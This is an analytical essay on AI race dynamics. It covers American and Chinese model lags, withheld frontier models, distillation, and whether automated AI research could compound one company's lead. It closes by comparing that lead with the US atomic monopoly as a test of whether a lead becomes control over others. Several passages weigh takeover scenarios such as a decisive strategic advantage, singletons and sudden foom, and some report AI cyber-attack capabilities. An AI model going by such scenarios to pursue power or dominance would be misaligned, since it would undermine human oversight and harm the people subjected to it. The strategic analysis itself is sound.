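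Open models are also cheap. AISI estimates that one full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. This supports the expectation that AI will become infrastructure, since a model six months out of date can still do a great deal of useful work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and another Chinese model, Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic annualised revenue of more than $65 billion. By contrast, they think nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for any economically valuable work.

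An older model can also do serious harm. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. The infrastructure comparison would look much weaker if the lag grew to several years, or if the few companies that train strong open models stopped releasing them.

### American and Chinese developers

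The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag largely measure the same companies. Epoch AI found that every model to lead its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. But it was about eight months behind, and performed much like GPT-5, on a list of tests that CAISI fixed before seeing any results. Some of CAISI's tests were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

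CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It treated models as students and tasks as questions, then estimated the ability θ of each model and the difficulty δ of each task that best explained the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's scale of ability, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times the odds. If V4 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI is an American agency with an interest in an American lead, but Epoch AI's index supports CAISI's estimate, with V4 at 149.7 and GPT-5 at 150.

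Other reports make the gap look almost negligible. Many rely on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. According to MeriTalk, Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent in October.

These percentages are misleading. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the ratings behind the Stanford figure were 1,503 and 1,464. Arena's scale works like the one for chess players, where only the difference between two ratings matters. A difference of 39 points means that people would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, that share would stay the same, but the percentage gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent. Voters may also be unable to tell which of two good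 answers came from the more capable model.

Measures of the American lead can differ widely, as they did for Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. When it came out in July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the lead, citing its high place in Arena's web page design tests. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind at hacking. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average. K3 reached step 17 of the simulated company attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten tries.

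By late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the Chinese lag at about six and a half months. This gap supports Kokotajlo's view more than the gaps between American companies do. If progress ran about 55 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, which is well within his range, the gap would match 30 years of that period. He and Christiano also agreed that a state was more likely than a company to turn a lead into military superiority. A Chinese model at the top of the index would be strong evidence against a durable American lead.

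Some people in the industry already treat the lead as time they can use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much time as they are ahead. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

### Models that companies hold back

All of these measures date a model from its release, but the company has it earlier. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it almost four months later. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the index for the last three weeks of that wait, although OpenAI had already announced a model that would score higher. OpenAI may have improved o3 before releasing it, so the exact size of its lead is unknown. These delays cancel out in comparisons if every company waits equally long, but if only the leader waits,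 its real lead is longer than its public one.

Companies have also begun to restrict who can use their models' most dangerous capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws without human help. Through Project Glasswing, it first gave the model to selected partners, who used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counts about 1,500 serious flaws that 21 organisations disclosed that June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. On a version of the index based on about fifteen cyber tests, Epoch AI found Mythos around seven months ahead of the trend. For a while, a few organisations could use capabilities that the public might otherwise have expected in late 2026.

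OpenAI's restriction in September 2026 was narrower. It began to sell GPT-6 Astra widely but limited the model's full cyber functions to a small group of testers. Even without such restrictions, ordinary customers of American companies may get less capability than the test scores suggest, because for the Kimi K3 comparison UK AISI and CAISI switched off safeguards that the companies leave on in their public versions.

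This is some evidence that companies can withhold a valuable capability without running short of money, which seemed unlikely given Christiano's argument against hoarding. But neither company behaved much like UberTool. Anthropic publicly described what Mythos could do and shared it with outsiders, and OpenAI still sold most of what Astra could do. Both restrictions covered hacking, where wide access carries an unusual risk, and left the companies free to earn money from coding and office work.

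Holding Mythos back did not preserve its lead for long either. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and AISI named both models for the size of their improvement. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed the simulated company attack. A clearer example of hoarding would be a company that used a model for its own research for a year while selling only much weaker ones. If rivals still caught up within a few months, the argument for hoarding would be weaker than it looks now.

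### Chips, computing capacity and revenue

The leaders are much further ahead in computing resources than in model capability. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI also estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

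American companies are adding capacity quickly. Epoch AI found that shipments of Broadcom-supplied TPUs, a family of AI chips, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s (the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit). Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with about $102 billion for China's main companies.

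China cannot easily close this gap with its other strengths. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that extra power is of little use without advanced chips and memory. She also doubts that returning researchers will make much difference soon. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

Revenue is almost as lopsided. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. This is partly because most of the Chinese companies give their best models away. The revenue gap fits Christiano's argument that companies get ahead by selling and reinvesting. It also gives some support to the view that leads will grow, because companies that earn more can keep buying more chips than their rivals. In Hanson's terms this is a cumulative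 advantage, though so far it has not produced a growing lead in models.

One reason may be distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Heffernan reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months. By the same estimate, Chinese companies close roughly half of that gap through distillation, which leaves the observed lead of six and a half months. The calculation assumes that the past relationship between computing power and test scores still holds, so 13 months is a rough guess.

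Anthropic also credits the American lead to chips and export controls, and accuses Chinese companies of "large-scale distillation attacks" that narrow the lead. Anthropic would benefit from rules against this practice, and China's embassy called similar accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. If the accusations are broadly right, though, Christiano's argument missed a drawback of selling, because each answer a company sells can help a rival train its next model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also be why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at web design. A developer can copy only the answers it can get, and American companies block many requests for help with hacking.

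American companies and officials are now trying to stop distillation, so the next year or two should be a useful test. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that this effort, together with export controls and the immaturity of China's own chips, could widen the Chinese lag to as much as nine months. If the lag grows towards 13 months as access to American models tightens, followers were depending on leaks that a leader can close, and Kokotajlo's case for secrecy will look stronger. If the lag stays near six months, followers can evidently keep up with far fewer chips and without copying, as people who expect advantages to spread would predict.

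## Whether automated AI research would lengthen a lead

The faster AI improves, the larger the gap that a six-month lag represents. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a soft takeoff could still give one project a decisive advantage. He corrected an error in that argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, explaining that he had confused a clock-time lead, such as six months, with an ideas lead, the number of useful discoveries that the leader has and the follower lacks. When everyone makes discoveries faster, an ideas lead of the same size amounts to less clock time.

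### Thirty ideas or three years

Some invented numbers make the mistake easier to see. Suppose a follower gains 10 discoveries a year and the leader has kept 30 to itself:

clock-time lead = ideas lead / ideas the follower gains per year

30 / 10 = 3 years

If research speeds up tenfold, the follower gains 100 discoveries a year and can make up the same 30 in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a hoard of 300.

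Kokotajlo assumed that a 30-year lead was enough for world domination in the industrial era, and that three years would be enough if progress ran ten times as fast. In this example, the speed-up raises progress from 10 ideas a year to 100, so both leads are worth 300 ideas. A project that is three years ahead before the speed-up leads by only 30 ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

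One reader asked whether the power to take over would depend on the leader's lead in ideas rather than its lead in clock time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", and admitted that his model was a bit janky. The choice makes little difference to his argument, because either way the leader has 30 ideas and needs about 300, so the outcome depends on how quickly it can add more.

### Who makes the discoveries

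In Kokotajlo's model, a project makes progress in proportion to the number of ideas it can use. He considers the case where every project keeps all its discoveries secret. If each project's stock of ideas doubles every year, and the leader has 200 when the follower has 100, the follower is one year behind. Three years later the leader has 1,600 and the follower 800. The leader's advantage in ideas has grown from 100 to 800, but the follower is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the second stays three seconds behind.

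The result changes if 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, which Kokotajlo compares to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. Suppose the leader starts 30 ideas ahead, then finds 10 a year that it keeps secret while everyone else publishes another 90. After three years its lead has doubled to 60 ideas, but a follower that gains 90 a year could make that up in eight months, compared with three years for the original lead.

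Kokotajlo made an exception for a company that does about 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He thought that share would probably be enough for a decisive advantage, but he didn't calculate it. The table shows how long a leader would take to go from 30 hoarded ideas to 300 if everyone else published everything.

| Leader's share of all discoveries | At 100 discoveries a year | At 1,000 discoveries a year |
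|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 27 years | 2.7 years |
| 30 per cent | 9 years | 0.9 years |

The exception therefore depends on the pace of research as well as the project's share of it. At ten times the old pace, even a project that did 30 per cent of the research would need nine years to get 300 ideas ahead. At a hundred times the old pace, a project that did only 10 per cent would need less than three. This supports Kokotajlo's original argument more than his correction suggests. But the lead would grow much more slowly against a close rival that also kept secrets. If the leader made 30 per cent of the discoveries and the rival 25 per cent, the leader would need more than five years to get 300 ideas ahead of the rival, even at a hundred times the old pace.

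Kokotajlo still expected leaks and spying to speed up less than the technology, but he did not know whether this would outweigh the fact that leads would be shorter in clock time. He predicted only that a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid progress.

### How automation could change the shares

If AI systems can do AI research, a company will no longer have to hire more people to increase its share of that research. It can run as many AI researchers as its computers allow, and its share of discoveries may come to depend on its share of the world's chips.

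*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why the change could be sudden. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year worldwide, while the total cognitive work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Suppose people supply 100 units of research and their effort grows by 4 per cent a year, while AI supplies one unit and grows only tenfold a year. The total would start at 101 and reach 114, 208 and 1,112 over the next three years. Although AI's contribution would grow at a constant rate, total research would rise by about 13 per cent in the first year and more than fivefold in the third.

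This forecast is for the whole world. If every leading company automated its research at the same time and kept the results secret, they would be like Kokotajlo's identical cars. The leader would be ahead by the same amount of time, but the gap in capability would be much larger. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a rival three months behind is 3.5 points behind. If automation made the score rise ten times as fast, that rival would be 35 points behind, which is two and a half years of progress at the recent pace. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, likewise warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could lead to large differences in capability and power.

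For the clock-time lead itself to grow, the leader must accelerate faster than its rivals. Three things would make this likely:

- The leader's own AI does most of the research it relies on, and the results stay inside the company.
- Each improvement helps with the next one by more than the next one has become harder.
- The company has enough computing capacity to run its AI researchers and test their ideas, and preferably more than its rivals have.

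How long each round of improvement takes also matters, as Yudkowsky argued in 2008. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this mathematically as the delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting rise in research productivity. A company that trains a better model but takes six months to put it to work may gain less than a rival that takes six weeks.

### When research speeds itself up

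Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better still. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, two of the economists who worked on Cunningham and colleagues' paper explain that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for full automation. The paper instead asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more outside resources, such as human researchers or chips.

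The answer depends on what happens when algorithms, the methods for training and running AI, become 1 per cent more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues add two effects on the amount of new improvement that researchers make each year:

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1 per cent change. The direct effect covers how past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The part in brackets is the feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find better algorithms.

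Suppose the direct effect is 0.4 and the loop adds another 0.4. A 1 per cent improvement then raises the yearly amount of new improvement by only 0.8 per cent, so the growth rate keeps falling unless someone adds researchers or chips. If the loop adds 0.8 instead, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates by itself. At a total of exactly 1, growth is steady. Yudkowsky thought steady growth unlikely, but he left out the people and computers that companies keep adding. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found a direct effect well below 1, and progress has stayed steady only because research effort kept growing.

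On this model, full automation therefore does not guarantee runaway progress, because improvements could become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. I. J. Good, by contrast, thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow from full automation.

Cunningham and colleagues then put rough numbers on the loop. They assume that algorithms have become three times as efficient each year while research effort has also tripled, so a given percentage increase in effort has produced an equal percentage improvement in algorithms. They also estimate that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch index. A one-point gain therefore takes algorithms about 15 per cent better. To keep the process going by itself, a model that scores one point higher must increase research effort by at least as much:

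1 × increase in research effort per point × 6.5 > 1

increase in research effort per point > 1 / 6.5 ≈ 15 per cent

The comparison with actual progress starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey for another recent Claude model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold of 15 per cent, which would have made them more than nine times as productive.

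Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Research also needs more than people's time, so its output normally rises by less than their productivity does.

But 9 per cent is an average, and later points have probably had a larger effect than earlier ones. If the first 10 points had made staff 1.5 times as productive and the last six had produced the rest of the gain, each of those six would have raised productivity by about 18 per cent, which is above the threshold. This split is hypothetical, but it is consistent with the published figures.

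The threshold is also uncertain. Researchers disagree about how quickly algorithms have been improving, partly because they count different methods. The table shows the threshold under four of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, with the rest of the calculation unchanged.

| Estimated yearly improvement in algorithms | Required increase in research effort per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18 per cent |
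| 3-fold | 15 per cent |
| 3.5-fold | 13 per cent |
| 10-fold | 7 per cent |

With the highest estimate, the 9 per cent figure would already be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold unless algorithms were also improving faster. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that AI progress has not yet become self-sustaining, and is of little use for predicting 2027. In its note, METR describes the calibration as very loose, and the two economists could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

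### How much research AI does now

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much of its research AI does. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. AI either collaborated closely with people or led on more than 90 per cent of the work. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

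This is a large change in six months, but Anthropic produced the figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. The change would suggest a growing lead only if Anthropic is ahead of other companies in automating research. Nobody can tell whether it is, or whether they are all moving together, until the others publish comparable figures.

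The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. If Claude could do its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Human review has become the bottleneck because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

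Other measures of how much AI helps differ widely. Between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold, twice the productivity gain that its staff reported. In companies' own tests, recent models beat people who had spent 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often failed at complex debugging. Anthropic also compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Models it released in 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This result is more relevant than the amount of code, because many people expected choosing what to try next to be the hardest part of research for AI.

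In August 2025, METR published forecasts of whether effective computing power, which combines chips with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Experts put the chance at 20 per cent, and a group of highly accurate forecasters put it at 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. These forecasts are compatible, since an AI could build its successor without making progress three times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full self-improvement has not arrived, is "not inevitable", and depends on having enough computing power.

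### Chips and other bottlenecks

Much of AI research consists of running experiments. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, with nearly all the rest going to experiments. A company that added a million AI researchers but no chips might produce ideas much faster than it could test them. Economists have tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but the results were inconclusive.

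Better algorithms may also need more chips before they are of any use. Most of the known improvements in training have helped large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version:

capability = computing power × the smaller of computing power and algorithm quality

If algorithm quality and computing power are both 10, capability is 100. Tripling the quality of the algorithms changes nothing until the company gets more chips, but doubling both from 10 to 20 raises capability to 400. If progress works this way, an AI research team could find excellent algorithms and then have to wait for new data centres. Better algorithms may depend on more chips partly because researchers had little reason to search for methods that suit smaller computers when their employers kept buying bigger ones.

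AI might also speed up only some of the research. Suppose a model's training needs two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 to 55. Even if AI eliminated that process, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce bursts of growth that stall once AI has used up the improvements it is good at finding.

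*Lossy self-improvement* predicts that such friction will make progress look more linear than exponential, because adding agents and computing power increases waste and repetition. That would limit how much a leader could gain from automation, even if AI took part in every stage of the work.

These bottlenecks affect some rivals more than others. If chips are the main limit, automated research should favour the companies with the most chips, so it would widen the American lead over China more than it would widen any American company's lead over another. If AI can find improvements that need few chips, a company with slightly better algorithms might extend its lead over rivals with equally large data centres.

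The need for chips also makes hoarding costly, as Christiano argued. Cunningham and colleagues treat revenue that pays for more chips as a separate feedback loop. A company that kept its best model for internal research would strengthen the research loop but weaken the financial one. But AI companies currently get most of their budgets from investors who expect future profits, which somewhat supports Kokotajlo's view that a leader could afford to wait.

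Even if a company pulled far ahead of its rivals, its lead might be limited to certain fields. AI learns fastest when a computer can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics. It might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at managing a factory or persuading a government. One of Kokotajlo's readers distinguished a "broad" advantage, across many abilities, from a "tall" one, which is overwhelming but in a single important ability. Automated research seems more likely to produce a tall advantage first.

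### Should planners set the scenario aside?

Narayanan and Kapur's forecast of thin margins excludes the possibility that one AI company pulls far ahead of the others. They point out that such a leap would have no historical precedent, and that many policymakers and investors do not want to bet on it and must plan for a world without it. They also observe that the main advances in training, including larger models and reinforcement learning, reached the leading companies at nearly the same time.

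Their planning argument is reasonable for an investor who needs to know whether a data centre will pay for itself, but a government trying to prevent domination must also prepare for outcomes it considers unlikely.

The evidence that companies advance together is more important. The best counterargument is that this evidence comes mostly from research done by people, so it may not show how fast the results of automated research would leak. The companies read the same papers, hired each other's staff and studied each other's products. A discovery that a company's AI makes in its own data centre has far fewer ways to spread if the company tells nobody. But companies may also have advanced together because they faced the same problems and independently found the same solutions. Similar AI researchers might do this even more often, in which case secrecy would protect the leader much less.

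*Foom & Doom 1* describes a different way for one project to leap ahead, without any self-improving AI. It argues that today's language models will never become superintelligent, but that a simpler and much more powerful kind of AI remains undiscovered. Its main evidence is the human brain, which learned to do science and build rockets without anyone redesigning it for each task. It guesses that going from the first impressive system of this kind to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas AI 2027, a well-known scenario, assumes millions. A team of 60 people could do 30 person-years of work in six months, so a rival seven months behind, which is an ordinary lag today, would be too late.

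The brain is evidence that a better learning method is possible, but not that the method could be perfected quickly once someone found it. The author concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money, and his examples of overlooked ideas include wheels on suitcases. He also expects the new kind of AI to need so little computing power that tens of thousands of groups could eventually build it. The first group could therefore keep its lead only by acting before the others found out, so his argument supports a sudden lead rather than a lasting one.

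### What measurement would settle the matter

The most useful experiment would measure how much a better model increases a company's research output. The company could randomly give some research teams the newest model and others the previous one, with the same number of chips per team, and compare how much they improved its algorithms. If a one-point improvement in the model consistently raised research output by more than about 15 per cent, there would be good reason to expect progress to become self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a similar trial and ask companies to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI. Figures on the computing power used to train models since 2024 would help to estimate the 15 per cent threshold more precisely.

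Such a trial would show whether AI research was accelerating, but all the leading companies might be accelerating together. To tell whether one company was pulling ahead, outsiders would need to know what share of its useful discoveries it had made itself and kept secret, the same share that appears in Kokotajlo's model. They would also need to know when each company's best internal model first reached a given score, rather than when that model was released.

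With those dates, anyone could calculate how long rivals took to match the leader and whether that delay grew as AI took over more of the research. If the delay stayed at a few months while the share of research led by AI rose from a quarter to more than half, automation would be speeding everyone up without lengthening the lead. If the delay grew from a few months to a year, and kept growing even though rivals had similar numbers of chips, the leader's discoveries would be compounding faster than rivals could copy or rediscover them.

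## Whether a lead turns into control over others

A company whose discoveries began to compound faster than its rivals could copy them would still have to make those rivals obey. The closest modern test of that step is the period from July 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. The United States also had the world's largest economy, while the Soviet Union had just lost more than 20 million people in World War II. Yet the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe during those four years.

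### The atomic monopoly

The United States had far fewer bombs than most people assumed. The American numbers below are declassified official figures, and the Soviet ones are estimates.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |

Even these numbers overstate what the United States could have done at short notice. It stored its bombs in pieces, and a team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one. For most of the period, only about 30 of its bombers could carry the bombs. In April 1947, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman that no bombs were ready to use.

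In May 1949 a committee of officers under Hubert Harmon, an air force general, assessed a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. Their assessment counts against Joshua Fox's suggestion that early atomic attacks could have brought the United States world domination.

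Some prominent people wanted the United States to act before its atomic monopoly ended. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. But Russell mostly argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Truman rejected preventive war. In 1950 the air force suspended a general who had publicly offered to destroy the Soviet bomb sites.

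Truman's government offered to give up its nuclear monopoly in return for a permanent system of international control. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production, inspect any country and punish violations, with no country able to veto the punishment. Once the system worked, the United States would destroy its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and would not give up its veto in a body where it expected to lose most votes. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, attributes the failure of such proposals to American lack of interest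 as well as to Stalin's distrust. The Baruch Plan was a serious attempt to create, by agreement, one part of what Bostrom called a singleton, an authority that nobody could defy.

Soviet espionage shortened the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet scientists tested a close copy on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. *Are you really in a race?* argues that the Soviet Union caught up in four years only because of this espionage. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, cites estimates that it would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies. If he is right, better security would have prolonged the monopoly by two or three years, which is a long time in a war, but would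 not have made it permanent.

### Why the monopoly did not become domination

The shortage of bombs is the simplest explanation. The United States had also demobilized, shrinking its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.6 million in 1947. Its bombers could destroy a Soviet city, but it had no army ready to occupy the Soviet Union afterwards.

American leaders may also have been unwilling to do it. Truman disliked the bomb and took control of its use away from the military the day after Nagasaki. A surprise attack on a recent ally would have appalled many voters, and allies in Western Europe would have suffered most from the Soviet response. Officials who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 also had less reason to hurry.

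The years just after the monopoly help distinguish between these explanations. In late 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs to the Soviet Union's five, and a Chinese army was driving American troops back in Korea, but Truman kept the war limited. Mateusz, a writer at the think tank Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States did not strike Moscow later in the 1950s either. By 1955 it had about 2,400 bombs and the Soviet Union about 200. A shortage of bombs cannot be the whole explanation, although by 1955 the Soviet Union could have retaliated by destroying much of Western Europe.

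The bomb was also poorly suited to everyday coercion. It may have deterred a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and it made American promises of protection more credible when NATO formed in 1949. But it did not stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in 1948 or Stalin from blockading West Berlin for almost a year. A threat to destroy Moscow over access to Berlin would not have been credible. An advanced AI might give its owner power that is easier to use, such as the ability to shut down a rival's electricity for an afternoon, so the nuclear monopoly is weaker evidence about AI than about weapons that can only destroy.

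Winning a war is also easier than governing afterwards. Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its enemies but failed to get the governments it wanted. This is a fair warning, but the cases differ. In Afghanistan and Iraq, American forces toppled the governments within weeks, and the trouble came later. The Allies did rewrite the political systems of Germany and Japan after 1945, with little resistance, because they had completely defeated both countries and kept large armies there.

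Kokotajlo claimed that a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world, and one of his readers offered Afghanistan as a counterexample. When the United States invaded in 2001, its opponents relied mostly on weapons from the Soviet war of the 1980s, and they still outlasted it. Kokotajlo accepted the example but wasn't sure what it implied for AI. The same reader doubted that Germany in 1939 could have conquered the Europe of 1910, because its tanks would have run out of fuel and 1910 industry could not have supplied more. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have conquered Western Europe before running out, or reorganised its economy within a year or two and tried again, but he allowed that he might be wrong. A lead in weapons depends on supplies that the leader may not control, which for an AI project include chips and electricity.

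### How far ahead the winners of past races were

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a table of strategically important technology races in the twentieth century. In each one, the United States and the Soviet Union were the first two countries to succeed. The approximate gaps between them were:

| Technology | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | 49 months |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | United States, 1952 | 36 months |
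| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | 4 months |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | 1 month |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | 60 months |

The size of some gaps depends on what counts as success. For intercontinental missiles, *Are you really in a race?* dates the first successful Soviet test to August 1957, 15 months before the first successful American one in November 1958. In 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion, nine months after the American hydrogen bomb test, but it did not have a true two-stage hydrogen bomb until 1955.

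Bostrom used the gaps in his table to consider whether two AI projects would go through a takeoff at the same time. If a takeoff lasts days, a follower even one month behind will start after the leader has finished. If it lasts months, either outcome is possible. If it lasts decades, several projects will be under way at once. The recent gaps of eight to fifteen weeks between American AI companies are towards the short end of his table, so by his reasoning only a quick takeoff would leave one company as the sole leader.

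None of the six leads gave the leader control over the follower. The five-year American lead in multiple-warhead missiles made little political difference because the Soviet Union could already destroy American cities with single-warhead missiles. The value of a lead depends on what the follower can still do with older technology.

### The Manhattan Project as a model for AI

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI.

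Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, compared the two in detail in about 2019. They made five objections:

- The Manhattan Project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, whereas nobody understands the principles behind intelligence.
- It had a well-defined engineering problem. After the first test everyone knew it had worked, but researchers do not agree on what would count as human-level AI.
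- Many of the best physicists had fled to the United States, and the government could put them to work on one goal in secret. AI experts work for competing companies.
- It cost $2 billion, or about $30 billion in the money of 2019, which Martin and Halina thought no AI project could match.
- Its scientists feared that Hitler would get the bomb first.

The point about money no longer holds. Five American companies are projected to make $764 billion in AI-related investments in 2026, more than 20 times the cost of the entire Manhattan Project. The lack of a theory has also been less of an obstacle than Martin and Halina expected, since developers have improved their models for years without one. Their point about testing is the most relevant to domination. The world could tell from an atomic explosion that a country had the bomb, whereas an AI project could cross an important threshold without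 anybody outside noticing.

Martin and Halina also found one strong similarity. The people who built the bomb did not decide how to use it. In the Franck Report of June 1945, physicists in Chicago warned that using the bomb in the war would start an arms race, and the government used it two months later. If AI follows this pattern, a company's technical lead could become a lead for the state where its laboratory is located.

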